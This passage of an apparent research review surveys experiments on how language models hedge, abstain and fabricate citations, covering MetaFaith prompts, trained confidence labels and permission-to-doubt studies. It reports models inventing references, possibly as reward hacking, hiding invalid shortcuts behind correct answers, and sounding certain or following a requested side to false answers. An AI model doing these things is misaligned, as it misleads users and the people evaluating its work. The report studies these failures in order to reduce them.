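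The same fault appeared in the experiments. Asked who produced the film *Yuva*, GPT-4o mini replied "A.R. Rahman" without a hedge. The answer had a decisiveness of 1 and a confidence of 0.40, so its faithfulness was 0.40. Four of the resampled answers named Mani Ratnam, who did produce the film, and two of those four included a hedge.

A wrong answer can score well on faithfulness if the model hedges it. When asked who wrote the screenplay of *Partner*, GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "Uncertain, but maybe Kumaar." The answer had a decisiveness of 0.25 and a confidence of 0.10, so its faithfulness score was 0.85. This is a good outcome for readers because the hedge warns them that the answer may be wrong.

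The measure can penalize a model for consistently admitting ignorance. GPT-4o mini said the author of *The New Troy*, a book by Alexandre Dumas, "is uncertain". Because the model gave much the same reply every time, the method treated it as fully confident in a hesitant statement and scored its faithfulness at only 0.35. Another weakness is that Gemini's ratings of decisiveness match human ratings only moderately well, with a correlation of about 0.67.

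The averaging can also reward a model for hedging every claim equally. The researchers sort answers into ten bands by confidence and average the scores across the bands, so that a model can't score well just by being sure of most things. If the bands cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly, a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. A model that gives every claim the same middling hedge, with a decisiveness of 0.5, scores about 0.75, because its decisiveness is never more than 0.5 from its confidence and is on average 0.25 away. Its labels would be useless for telling claims apart. A rise from 0.5 towards 0.75 may therefore mean that a model places its hedges better, or only that it hedges more.

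### What an instruction to hedge achieves

Liu, Yona and colleagues tested 16 models on 10 datasets, with 1,000 questions from each. The datasets covered trivia, science, mathematics, common sense and questions with no answer. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Without instructions about uncertainty, the models' average faithfulness scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Their answers often contained no hedges and sounded almost completely certain, even when resampling showed that the models' confidence was very low.

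A generic instruction told the models, if uncertain, to "convey this uncertainty linguistically by precisely hedging this answer". This raised scores slightly, from 0.45 to 0.51 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.52 to 0.60 for Qwen2.5 72B, one of the larger open models. Three other wordings did about as well, including one that asked models to express confidence "as a human would", and no wording was best for every model. Even with the best wording chosen separately for each dataset, no model averaged more than 0.62.

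More elaborate prompts added at most 0.08 to a model's average. The researchers tried 12 strategies, including worked examples, step-by-step instructions, a promised reward and a shy personality, on five models that had no documents to check against. Having the model review and revise its answer, which resembles the check after drafting in Anthropic's guide, raised GPT-4o mini from 0.57 to 0.64 but lowered Qwen2.5 7B from 0.58 to 0.53.

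MetaFaith, the researchers' own method, is a way of writing a system instruction. Its most effective version tells the model that it has "high metacognitive sensitivity", meaning that it is good at sensing how sure it is. The instruction also lists phrases with probabilities taken from a survey of how people understand them, such as "almost certain" (0.92), "about even" (0.51), "unlikely" (0.21) and "almost no chance" (0.07). GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 20 variants of the instruction, and the exact wording made little difference.

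On 14 models, MetaFaith improved faithfulness by up to 61%. The largest gain in a model's average score was 0.30 over no instruction and 0.24 over the generic one. The researchers also tried removing the statement about metacognition, using PopQA, a set of trivia questions about mostly obscure people and works:

| Model | Generic instruction | Phrase list only | Metacognition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
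| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72–0.74 |

They conclude that the metacognitive part is crucial, but either part alone produces at least half of the gain, and a plain list of phrases is much easier to write and explain. Telling a model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty doesn't make it good at this, and the benefit may come partly from more hedging. All the scores in the table are at or below 0.75, the score a model could get by hedging indiscriminately.

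Three graduate students who work with language models compared 120 pairs of answer sets and judged which set conveyed the model's confidence in a more helpful, reliable and informative way. They preferred the MetaFaith set in 83% of the comparisons and agreed closely with one another. The other set came from models given the generic instruction, although the paper's abstract describes it as the models' "original generations". These preferences don't show that the hedges fell on the false claims.

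The paper also reports that MetaFaith largely preserved accuracy. But in a later study with several of the same researchers, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026), MetaFaith lowered accuracy from 31% to 28% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 55% to 51% for Qwen3 8B. The researchers also applied MetaFaith to newer and stronger models, using a revised version of the faithfulness score. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61. Greater general ability had evidently not solved the problem, although no one has published such scores for the leading models of late 2026.

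A model can write "probably" about a claim and give it a percentage that doesn't fit. When Liu, Yona and colleagues compared the models' hedges with the percentages the models stated, instead of using resampling, the two matched poorly, with scores between 0.15 and 0.36 under the generic instruction.

### Whether hedging words keep their meaning

A model's hedges can be informative even if it uses them in its own way. If a model always used "perhaps" for claims it was 90% sure of, a user could learn to read the word as 90%. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this kind of consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For each hedge, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence, again estimated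 by resampling, over the sentences that contained it.

This average predicted confidence fairly well on new questions from the same dataset, with typical errors of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On other datasets, the errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, with GPT-5's rising from 0.11 to 0.26. The meaning of a hedge changed with the task, and several models used the same word for less certain claims when the questions were harder.

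Within a task, a model's average confidence was also similar whichever hedge it used, even though its confidence in individual answers usually ranged from 0 to 1. For larger models, however, the averages formed several distinct clusters, which suggests that these models can express a few coarse levels of confidence but not the fine gradations that English offers.

For most models, much of the apparent consistency in how they ranked hedges came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Liu and Cohan checked whether a hedge that went with higher confidence than another on one dataset also did so on the next. When they counted "no hedge" as one of the expressions, the correlation between rankings was 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.88 for Qwen3 32B. When they left out the unhedged sentences, the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.27. Qwen3 1.7B was an exception and stayed at 0.78.

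Whether a model hedges is therefore more informative than how strongly it hedges. This is a reason to prefer a label that is either present or absent, such as [Unverified], to a graded scale like the one in *Prompt Engineering*. Readers can't rely on the difference between neighbouring steps on a scale, even though more steps look more informative.

Liu and Cohan also ran four models with a MetaFaith-style instruction. The models' hedges then differed less in the confidence they expressed, with the spread relative to the average shrinking by 29% to 55%. This fits the suspicion that the instruction raises faithfulness scores partly by making models hedge more of their claims. A user who wants to know which of ten references to check first might gain little from the instruction.

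These experiments compare hedges with intrinsic confidence, but users care more about whether a claim is true. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) compared hedges with accuracy. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on seven datasets ranging from school mathematics to medicine and law. For each hedge, they calculated how often answers containing it were correct, then used that rate to predict accuracy on other questions.

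Within a dataset, the predictions were off by 8.2 percentage points on average. Across datasets the error was 17.7 points, slightly worse than the 16.6 points from asking the models for a percentage. The ranking of hedges also varied widely between datasets, with an average correlation of 0.21, though more accurate models were more consistent.

Hedged answers were correct more often on easy datasets than on hard ones. If the same holds for citations, "I believe this study exists" is a weaker assurance on a niche topic than on a famous one. Someone looking for fabricated citations would also want a label that reliably means "this is probably false", but few hedges met that standard. Only four of the 49 combinations of model and dataset included a frequently used hedge whose answers were correct less than 10% of the time.

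### Labels on everything, on nothing, or only at the start

An instruction can fail by making the model label every sentence. The Reality Filter's first rule would do this if followed literally. There seems to be no published count of how often instructed models label everything.

The nearest evidence comes from a trained model. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) took a model's own answers, added hedges that matched its confidence, as measured by resampling, and trained the model on the result. They aimed to change how sure it sounded without changing what it claimed. When Liu, Caciularu and colleagues inspected answers from models trained this way, they found repeated hedging phrases and sentence patterns, especially in long answers. This repetition makes individual hedges easier to skip over, though it doesn't prove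 that they were misplaced.

The evidence is much stronger for the opposite failure, in which the model labels nothing. Models normally behave this way without an instruction, as their near-total certainty in the MetaFaith experiments showed. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) also found most models' hedges poorly calibrated under default prompting, and reports that improvement depends on explicit prompting or further training. An instruction reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In the MetaFaith experiments, models still tended to overstate their certainty after the generic instruction, and some barely changed. Tülu 3 70B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, averaged 0.37 with no instruction and only 0.50 with the best wording for each dataset.

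A model might also label its first few paragraphs carefully and then stop. Nobody appears to have measured this in instructed models. The main experiments on hedging used answers too short to detect it. Liu, Yona and colleagues capped answers at 250 tokens, or somewhat under 200 words, and Liu and Cohan asked for succinct ones, which is a very different task from writing a literature review with 30 references. All of these studies also tested ordinary hedging phrases, and models may handle bracketed tags differently.

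### Training a model to label

Besides giving instructions, developers can train a model to attach a confidence score to each part of an answer. Recent attempts mostly use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training makes those that earn higher rewards more likely. These attempts differ in whether the confidence score should match the truth or the model's intrinsic confidence.

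In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a number from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer, showing how confident it is that the sentence is true. During training, another model checks each sentence against web pages or Wikipedia articles, and the reward is highest when the number agrees with the result. A confident score on a false sentence is penalized most. The training doesn't penalize the false sentence itself, so a model can earn the full reward for writing an error and scoring it 0, and the error stays in the answer, as in the worked example.

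The researchers compared this with prompting the same small model, Llama 3 8B, for its confidence. On biographies, the rank correlation between the prompted scores and the accuracy of the sentences was 0.11, which is close to useless. After reinforcement learning with LoVeC, it was between 0.65 and 0.69. A strong resampling method reached 0.64 but took about 20 times as long, because it generates many answers instead of one. Adding resampling to LoVeC raised the correlation by about 0.05, so resampling provides some information that the trained scores don't capture.

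LoVeC may also ease the worry about long answers. Zhang and colleagues report that the score for a sentence depended on that sentence and not on the scores before it, though this doesn't show that an instructed model would behave the same way.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents CURE, a method that trains a model to break its answer into single claims and label each with a probability. Software can then drop every claim whose probability is below a chosen threshold before composing the final text. A higher threshold gives fewer errors but also less information.

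On FactBench, a set of questions that call for long factual answers, CURE raised the AUROC of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.54 to 0.67. On biographies it made no improvement (0.69 before and 0.68 after). The "before" scores come from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, so this isn't a comparison with an instructed model. Both scores after CURE are below the 0.70 in the worked example, so the labelling rates invented for that example were, if anything, optimistic. CURE did raise the share of correct claims in biographies, from 45.7% to 65.9%.

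In one failed attempt, Liu and Wang rewarded correct claims and accurate confidence together. As training went on, more of the claims were correct, so the model learned that high confidence was nearly always rewarded. About 95% of its confidence scores ended up above 0.9. They avoided this by training the confidence scores separately, before the final training for accuracy. This suggests how a model trained mainly to be correct could come to sound sure of everything.

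Liu, Caciularu and colleagues designed metacognitive feedback to improve faithfulness. The model writes a confidence score for each sentence, then predicts how well its scores match its resampled confidence. Among answers with better-than-average scores, training gives extra weight to those where that prediction was accurate. A second model can then turn the numbers into varied, natural hedges. The researchers trained on only 2,000 trivia questions, but the gains carried over to science, mathematics and other tasks, and accuracy didn't fall. After training, both models scored above 0.8 for faithfulness, which uniform hedging is unlikely to explain.

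| Method and test | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoVeC, biographies | Rank correlation with accuracy | 0.11 (prompted for confidence) | 0.65–0.69 |
| CURE, FactBench | AUROC | 0.54 (word probabilities) | 0.67 |
| CURE, biographies | AUROC | 0.69 (word probabilities) | 0.68 |
| Metacognitive feedback, Llama 3.1 8B | Faithfulness | 0.67 (MetaFaith instruction) | 0.84 |
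| Metacognitive feedback, Qwen3 8B | Faithfulness | 0.63 (MetaFaith instruction) | 0.83 |

Trained models did much better than instructed ones where the two were compared. The trained eight-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models also scored higher on faithfulness than GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did with a MetaFaith instruction. But all three methods require access to the model's weights, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have. None of the researchers trained or tested their models on citations, so it is unknown whether a trained score would pick out Halvorsen and Pryce.

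## Does permission to express doubt reduce fabricated citations?

Suppose the student tells the model that it may say when it is unsure of a source. The model could give fewer references, which might remove the invented Halvorsen and Pryce study but might also remove the real Mueller and Oppenheimer study. It could drop only the invented study, or it could give both and label the invented one as unverified.

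Citing less and choosing better both reduce the number of fabricated citations, each through a different part of this product:

fabricated citations per answer = citations per answer × share of citations that are fabricated

Suppose a model gives ten references, four of them fabricated. If it gives only five and chooses them no better, the number of fabricated references falls to two, but three real references are lost as well. If it drops only three of the fabricated references, one fabricated reference and all six real ones remain. Labeling references as doubtful changes neither how many the model gives nor what share are fabricated, so it helps only if a reader or a program acts on the labels.

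### An experiment with 43,200 answers

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested permission to express doubt on twelve open-weight models, registering the hypotheses and planned analysis before querying any model. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, medicine and other academic research. A third called for well-known works, a third called for real but rarely cited works, and a third had no correct citation because they asked about things that do not exist.

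Each model answered every question four times, closed-book, with a different ending each time:

- The plain version had no ending.
- The citation version asked for at least two academic citations.
- The doubt version told the model to say plainly if it was not certain that a source exists, because "uncertainty is preferred over a wrong citation".
- The length version asked for a thorough answer of at least three paragraphs and did not mention sources.

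The twelve models were three base models, which have had no post-training, and nine versions of them taken after successive stages of post-training. A program looked up each citation in bibliographic and legal databases, and a language model with web search then reviewed nearly all of the results. An answer counted as a fabrication if it contained at least one fabricated citation.

In the post-trained models, asking for citations raised the share of answers containing fabrications from 34.2% to 73.7%. Longer answers have room for more citations, but length alone doesn't explain the rise, because asking for longer answers raised the rate only to about 45%.

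Across all twelve models, the request hardly changed the share of answers that cited anything, which was 67.7% in the plain version and 66.6% in the citation version. But the answers with citations contained 2.2 on average instead of 1.3. Even on questions about well-known works, the share with a fabrication rose from 16% to 45%, plausibly because a model may recall the one work the question is about and then have to produce a second to meet the quota.

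In the base models, the rate fell instead, from 9.0% to 0.8%. Base models often don't follow instructions, and these mostly stopped citing when asked to cite, so the fall hardly reflects caution. Naboulsi later added three more models, and one of them, the base version of Qwen2.5 72B, rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, so the fall doesn't hold for base models in general. With the larger set, the rise in post-trained models was almost the same, from 35.2% to 74.9%.

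Post-training greatly increased fabrication. On questions about little-cited works, the estimated rate rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final versions. Most of the increase came in the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns from example answers. Much of the difference is that post-trained models cite more often. OLMo 2 13B gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers before post-training and 76.3% after.

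Naboulsi also tested whether a careless evaluator would reward this behaviour. A simple scoring model, using only surface features such as the number of citations and the plausibility of author names, rated the final version's answer above the base version's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52%, close to chance. An evaluator who counts sources without checking them would therefore favour the models that fabricate more. This fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues that common ways of marking answers reward guessing, but it doesn't prove that such rewards caused the fabrication. Post-trained models also follow instructions more readily, and a model that obeys a request for sources without being able to check them will invent some. Naboulsi's answer to the question in the title is "possibly, but not proven".

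### Did the models cite less or choose better?

Permission to express doubt had a large effect in the opposite direction. The table covers all twelve models. The last two columns are calculated from Naboulsi's published rates:

| Version | Citations per answer | Answers that cite | Answers with a fabrication | Citing answers with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.87 | 67.7% | 33.5% | about 49% |
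| Citations | 1.48 | 66.6% | 52.2% | about 78% |
| Doubt | 0.46 | 31.9% | 11.2% | about 35% |
| Length | 0.97 | 70.2% | 37.4% | about 53% |

The doubt version cut the share of answers with fabricated citations from 33.5% under the plain version to 11.2%. The models cited less than half as often, and they fabricated less often when they did cite.

The share of answers containing a fabrication fell by 22 percentage points, mostly because the models cited less often. If they had cited in only 31.9% of answers but fabricated as often as before when they did cite, about 16% of answers would have contained a fabrication. More reliable citations account for the remaining fall from 16% to 11%. Calculating the two steps in the opposite order attributes a larger share to reliability, about 10 of the 22 points, but still less than half.

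The improvement in choosing looks real. Answers that cited something contained slightly more citations each under the doubt version than under the plain version (1.4 against 1.3), which would normally make a fabrication more likely. The models also held back most where they had the least information to draw on. The share of fabricating answers fell from 16.2% to 11.4% on questions about well-known works, from 29.4% to 8.2% on little-cited works, and from 55.0% to 13.9% where no correct citation existed.

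These figures combine base and post-trained models, but people who use chatbots deal only with post-trained ones. Naboulsi doesn't publish a separate post-trained rate for the doubt version, but it can't be above about 15%. Post-trained models gave three quarters of the answers, so their rate would be that high only if the base models had fabricated nothing. The post-trained rate in the plain version, measured the same way, was 39.5%.

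Naboulsi's statistical model does separate the two groups. Its coefficients imply that permission to express doubt cut the odds of a fabrication in post-trained models by about a third on well-known works, by 88% on little-cited works and by 91% where there was nothing correct to cite. The effect varied a lot between models, more than the effect of any other version.

With permission to express doubt, the share of answers that cited something and contained no detected fabrication also fell, from about 34% to 21%. Roughly three of these apparently sound answers were lost for every five fabricating ones. Losing some of them probably did no harm, because the reviewing model checked only whether a work existed, so a real work that had nothing to do with the question counted as sound. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether permission to doubt reduces misattributed citations.

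Naboulsi describes the models' abstention rate as "near-zero" and suggests that this is typical of models of their size, which is hard to reconcile with the abstention rate of 41.24% given elsewhere in the paper. The 41.24% is exactly the share of analysed answers that contained no citation, whatever the reason. Naboulsi does not define the "near-zero" rate, which may refer to answers that openly decline. However, citing fell from 67.7% to 31.9%, which shows that the models did respond to the permission to express doubt, whether or not they said so. Naboulsi did not record whether the remaining fabricated citations came with a warning.

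### How much weight the experiment can bear

The reviewing model made many mistakes. Naboulsi checked 150 of the final verdicts by hand, judging each citation before seeing the verdict. When the reviewing model had called a citation fabricated, it was right in 48 of 60 cases, and the whole procedure caught 78% of the citations that Naboulsi considered fabricated. Because of these errors, and because no second person checked Naboulsi's labels, the absolute rates are rough. Under an alternative scoring that trusted the databases whenever they reported a match, asking for citations still raised the rate, but from 31.7% to 57.2% instead of from 34.2% to 73.7%.

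Partway through the work, the reviewing model also began to label more citations as fabricated, and it continued to do so. Naboulsi tested whether this change affected some versions more than others. One test found that it did, with the difference entirely in the doubt version. Naboulsi cautions against trusting that test because the few citations that remain under permission to doubt are an unusual selection. Even so, the result for permission to doubt is less secure than the result for asking for citations. But such errors seem unlikely to explain a fall of two thirds, especially as the drop in citing does not depend on the reviewing model.

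A larger gap is that the main experiment included no closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All the models it tested have 8 to 72 billion parameters and belong to families from 2024. In an earlier pilot with one closed model, a version of Claude Haiku, asking for a long answer raised fabrication more than asking for citations did. This is the reverse of the main result, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to closed models. The instruction also came directly after each question. A system instruction is further from the question and may compete with other rules, so its effect could be weaker.

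### A signal inside the model

A model can choose its citations better only if it processes real and invented ones differently. Naboulsi looked for such a difference in Tülu 3 8B, one of the post-trained models, using a probe, which is a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe was trained on citations from half of the questions and distinguished real from invented citations in the other half with an AUROC of 0.89.

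A measure of each question's difficulty separated real from fabricated citations hardly better than chance (0.52), so the probe was not just detecting hard questions. It was not detecting falsehood in general either, because another probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements, scored 0.95 on such statements but 0.43 on citations, no better than guessing. If this holds for other models, a probe trained on references could catch many invented ones that a general-purpose lie detector would miss.

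An AUROC of 0.89 is far higher than the 0.56 for spontaneous hedges in *Wrong with Confidence*, although the models and tasks differ. It suggests that a model can contain the information needed for a good label even when its wording doesn't reflect it, but doesn't show that the model can express this information when asked. A developer with access to the weights could run a probe alongside the model. Naboulsi had to use a compressed copy of this small model because of limited hardware, and did not test the larger models.

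### Permission to abstain when the question is faulty

Experiments on other tasks help show when permission works well. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 20 sets of questions, many of which have no definite answer. Some of these rest on a false premise. Others leave out something essential, such as a question that asks how much medicine to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The study measured how often the models abstained when they should.

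A system instruction describing when a model should not answer made both standard models and reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, abstain more often. Precision did not fall significantly, meaning that the models did not start abstaining much more often on questions they could have answered. Kirichenko and colleagues still doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying problem, which they consider a failure to reason about uncertainty.

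Their comparison of reasoning models with the standard models they came from supports that doubt. Training for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where it made answers more accurate. The models often expressed uncertainty in their chains of thought but still gave a definite answer. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

The researchers defined abstention broadly enough that a caveat or an expression of doubt could count, as well as a refusal to answer. The results therefore combine abstention and labelling as defined in this report, and a higher score could come from either.

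*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives exact figures for a similar two-sentence instruction, which tells the model to answer if the given information is enough and to abstain if the question is "unanswerable from the given information". Li and Gu tested it on three sizes of Qwen3, an open reasoning model, with 744 problems in mathematics, history and science, some of which lacked a necessary fact. One of their examples asks for the price of a 36-minute call from a payphone whose rate changes after the sixteenth minute, but omits the first rate.

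| Model | Abstained correctly, no instruction | Abstained correctly, with instruction | Answered correctly, no instruction | Answered correctly, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 53.5% | 69.6% | 84.7% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.0% | 74.8% | 90.6% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.8% | 78.7% | 92.1% | 90.0% |

The "abstained" columns cover the unanswerable problems and the "answered" columns the answerable ones. With the instruction, the models wrongly abstained on fewer than 1% of answerable problems. They also reasoned more briefly. On unanswerable problems, Qwen3 4B used about 1,650 tokens on average, down from about 4,500, apparently because it stopped working through one assumption after another.

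Li and Gu argue that the instruction worked because the models had often already detected that a fact was missing, and it gave them an alternative to answering. Without the instruction, Qwen3 4B often wrote in its chain of thought that a fact was missing. In over 40% of these cases, it then made up an assumption and answered anyway. Training can have a stronger effect. After ten training steps on the payphone problem alone, Qwen3 4B correctly abstained on 86.1% of unanswerable problems with no instruction, although it now also abstained on 3.2% of answerable ones.

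Citations are a harder case. A careful reader of the payphone problem can see that the rate is missing, but nothing in the note-taking question shows that the model has no study of schoolchildren to cite. The model has to judge that from its own memory. This may be why permission to express doubt had so little downside for Li and Gu's models, while Naboulsi's dropped many apparently sound citations along with the fabricated ones.

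Omar and colleagues (2025) planted a false detail in medical questions. The error was in the question itself, but the model needed medical knowledge to recognise it. A cautionary prompt helped, but the model still elaborated on the false detail in 44% of answers, down from 66% without the prompt.

### Permission on hard problems in newer models

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, tested permission to abstain in stronger, closed models, though again not on citations. They gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and focused on correct answers reached by an invalid shortcut. For example, a model might guess a formula, check it against a few cases and present it as a known result. Like a fabricated citation, such an answer looks like support for a conclusion but provides none.

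The researchers wrote four instructions against shortcuts. Each also allowed the model to write "CANNOT SOLVE RIGOROUSLY" instead of answering. They included this option because they expected a model without it to hide its shortcuts.

| Instruction | Abstained | Used a shortcut | Correct | Correct without a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 22.3% | 41.5% | 34.7% |
| List of forbidden shortcuts | 13.2% | 10.5% | 38.3% | 34.8% |
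| Show that the answer must hold | 16.5% | 9.6% | 37.6% | 34.1% |
| Explain how solutions will be graded | 13.1% | 12.6% | 39.8% | 35.1% |
| Plan first and mark guessed steps | 22.5% | 6.9% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

On a particularly hard set of mathematics problems, the last instruction, which gave the models permission to abstain, raised their abstention rate from 0% to 27.3%.

The first three instructions roughly halved the use of shortcuts and left the share of properly solved problems almost unchanged. The strictest instruction reduced shortcuts further but also began to suppress good solutions. All the shortcut figures are probably too low, because the panel of language models checking for them missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts had confirmed.

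The three models also responded very differently to the same instructions. Under the strictest one, GPT-5.2 abstained on 33.6% of problems, Claude Opus 4.7 on 23.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 10.4%. Although GPT-5.2 abstained most, its share of properly solved problems fell only from 19.6% to 18.5%, so it mostly withheld solutions that would have been wrong or invalid. Claude Opus 4.7 abstained less, but its share fell from 41.2% to 33.0%. Topaz and colleagues found a similar contrast between Claude models asked for references. An instruction that makes one model suitably careful could make another withhold many correct answers.

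### When the number of references is fixed

Naboulsi's models could avoid fabricating by not citing, but an instruction that sets an exact number of references removes that option. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.3, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3 for references on ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. They turned off web search, and their prompt prohibited fabrication but required exactly ten references per topic, all from 2020 or later.

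The models delivered all 300 references. Two specialists, who did not know which model had produced which reference, found that 85 (28.3%) did not exist. The rate was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4. The study did not test a prompt without the ban on fabrication, so the ban may have helped somewhat, but it did not lead the models to return fewer references. The quota and the demand for recent work probably increased fabrication, as similar demands did in the experiments by Naser and by Zhao, Tang and Qian.

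Even when the number of references is fixed, a model can still choose them better or label the ones it doubts. No experiment described here measured how many references models fabricated when told to tag doubtful ones as speculative or unverified. Ren and colleagues came close by having models mark guessed steps, but the same instruction also required a plan and allowed abstention, so the effect of marking alone is unknown.

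In Seifi and Seyfi's data, a missing identifier was something like an unrequested label. Of the fabricated references, 54.1% had neither a DOI nor a PubMed ID, compared with 26.0% of the others. Seifi and Seyfi see this as a sign that the models were partly calibrated. Used as a label for fabrication, a missing identifier has an AUROC of about 0.64.

Part of the link between missing identifiers and fabrication comes from differences between the models, since DeepSeek-V3 nearly always gave an identifier and rarely invented a reference. The link is weaker within a single model. GPT-5.3 left out the identifier for 59% of its fabricated references and about 36% of the rest. For Grok-4 the figures were 60% and 48%, a difference too small to give readers much help in deciding which references to check.

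Even among the 198 references that had an identifier, 39 were fabricated. In 36 of these, the identifier was wrong or broken, so anyone who followed it would have discovered the problem. In the other three, it led to a real publication.

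## Does requiring counter-arguments help?

People require counter-arguments to make a model's answers less one-sided, and they hope this will also expose poorly supported claims. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers tested it on people decades before anyone used it in prompts.

### Considering the opposite

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people are overconfident because they overlook evidence against their own answers. They had 73 paid volunteers answer two-option general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and state how likely each answer was to be right. For another ten questions, the volunteers first had to write down every reason they could find for and against both options.

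Without this exercise, the volunteers were right 62.9% of the time and 72.0% confident on average, so they were overconfident by 9.1 percentage points. With it, they were right 66.9% of the time and 69.7% confident, which reduced the gap to 2.8 points. The fall in confidence was statistically significant, but the rise in accuracy was not.

A second experiment, with 200 volunteers, tested which reasons helped. Each volunteer chose an answer, then wrote the best reason for it, the best reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason in favour changed almost nothing. Writing a reason against improved the calibration score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, from 0.015 to 0.009. Koriat and colleagues concluded that only contradicting reasons help, which is a little stronger than their figures support. The group that wrote one of each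 improved by the same amount, from 0.012 to 0.006, though its improvement was not statistically significant.

When volunteers wrote one reason of each kind, the reason against often only qualified the reason in favour. A model told to "give both sides" could produce equally weak objections. The researchers also asked 44 people to give a reason for each option before choosing, and this did not improve calibration either. Whether the reasons came before or after the choice seems to have mattered little, although some of these people may have privately settled on an answer first.

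Koriat and colleagues did not analyse the content of the reasons, so their experiments do not show whether a reason has to be true to reduce overconfidence. This matters a great deal for language models because they can invent reasons.

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran two experiments, on how people judge new evidence about social issues and how they test an impression of somebody's personality. The researchers told some participants to consider the opposite and gave others materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Both approaches reduced bias more than telling participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This suggests that telling people what to look for works better than telling them to be objective.

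Later work broadly supports the technique. According to the review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, considering the opposite has reduced overconfidence, confirmation bias and hindsight bias, mostly in laboratory studies of students. But in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, it lowered some of the ratings that an earlier high score had inflated and left others unchanged.

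A study co-written by Britt, a psychologist at Northern Illinois University, gave people the task closest to asking a model for evidence. Its 86 participants researched a proposal and wrote an essay for or against it. Those told to research both sides used significantly more information from the other side. So the instruction can make people's writing less one-sided, as well as making them less sure of themselves.

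### Does a model lean towards the view in the question?

The argument for requiring counter-arguments is that a model asked only to support a thesis will collect whatever support it can recall and may invent the rest. If it must also look for objections, it may find that the thesis is weak and report that.

Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) tested part of the first step in *Confirming Our Biases?*. They asked six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano, yes-or-no questions on ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle. Each prompt opened with the user's own belief. The researchers paired every belief with its opposite, so a model that ignored the belief and always picked a side would agree with the user half the time. The models agreed in 47% to 57% of their answers, so stating a belief had little effect. Gemini leaned towards the user's belief slightly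 more than its 50% agreement rate suggests, because it disagreed in only 42% of answers and took no side in the rest.

Telling the models what to look for had a much larger effect. When the prompt added "Please focus on reasons and evidence that support my own view", or the same sentence with "challenge" instead of "support", between 59% (Claude) and 84% (Gemini) of answers went in the requested direction. When the question was whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, 75% of answers across the models did so. The instruction pointed to the true answer in half of those prompts, so the models must have given the false answer in at least half of the others. Some justified a false answer by citing spherical or hyperbolic geometry. More reasoning effort did not help.

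An instruction to challenge a view can reverse the model's verdict instead of just adding objections, even when the view is correct. But the prompts that caused these reversals asked for evidence on one side only and then required a yes or no. A prompt that asks for objections and then for an overall judgement may be less harmful.

A question can also be leading without stating a belief. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, compared wordings such as "What evidence supports the view that MSG is harmful to humans in small doses?" with versions that asked what evidence challenges the view. They tested three small open models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. Llama 3.1 8B answered 49% of the questions correctly when they were worded neutrally, but only 4% correctly in all three wordings, the neutral one and the two leading ones. For Mistral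 7B, the figures were 64% and 30%.

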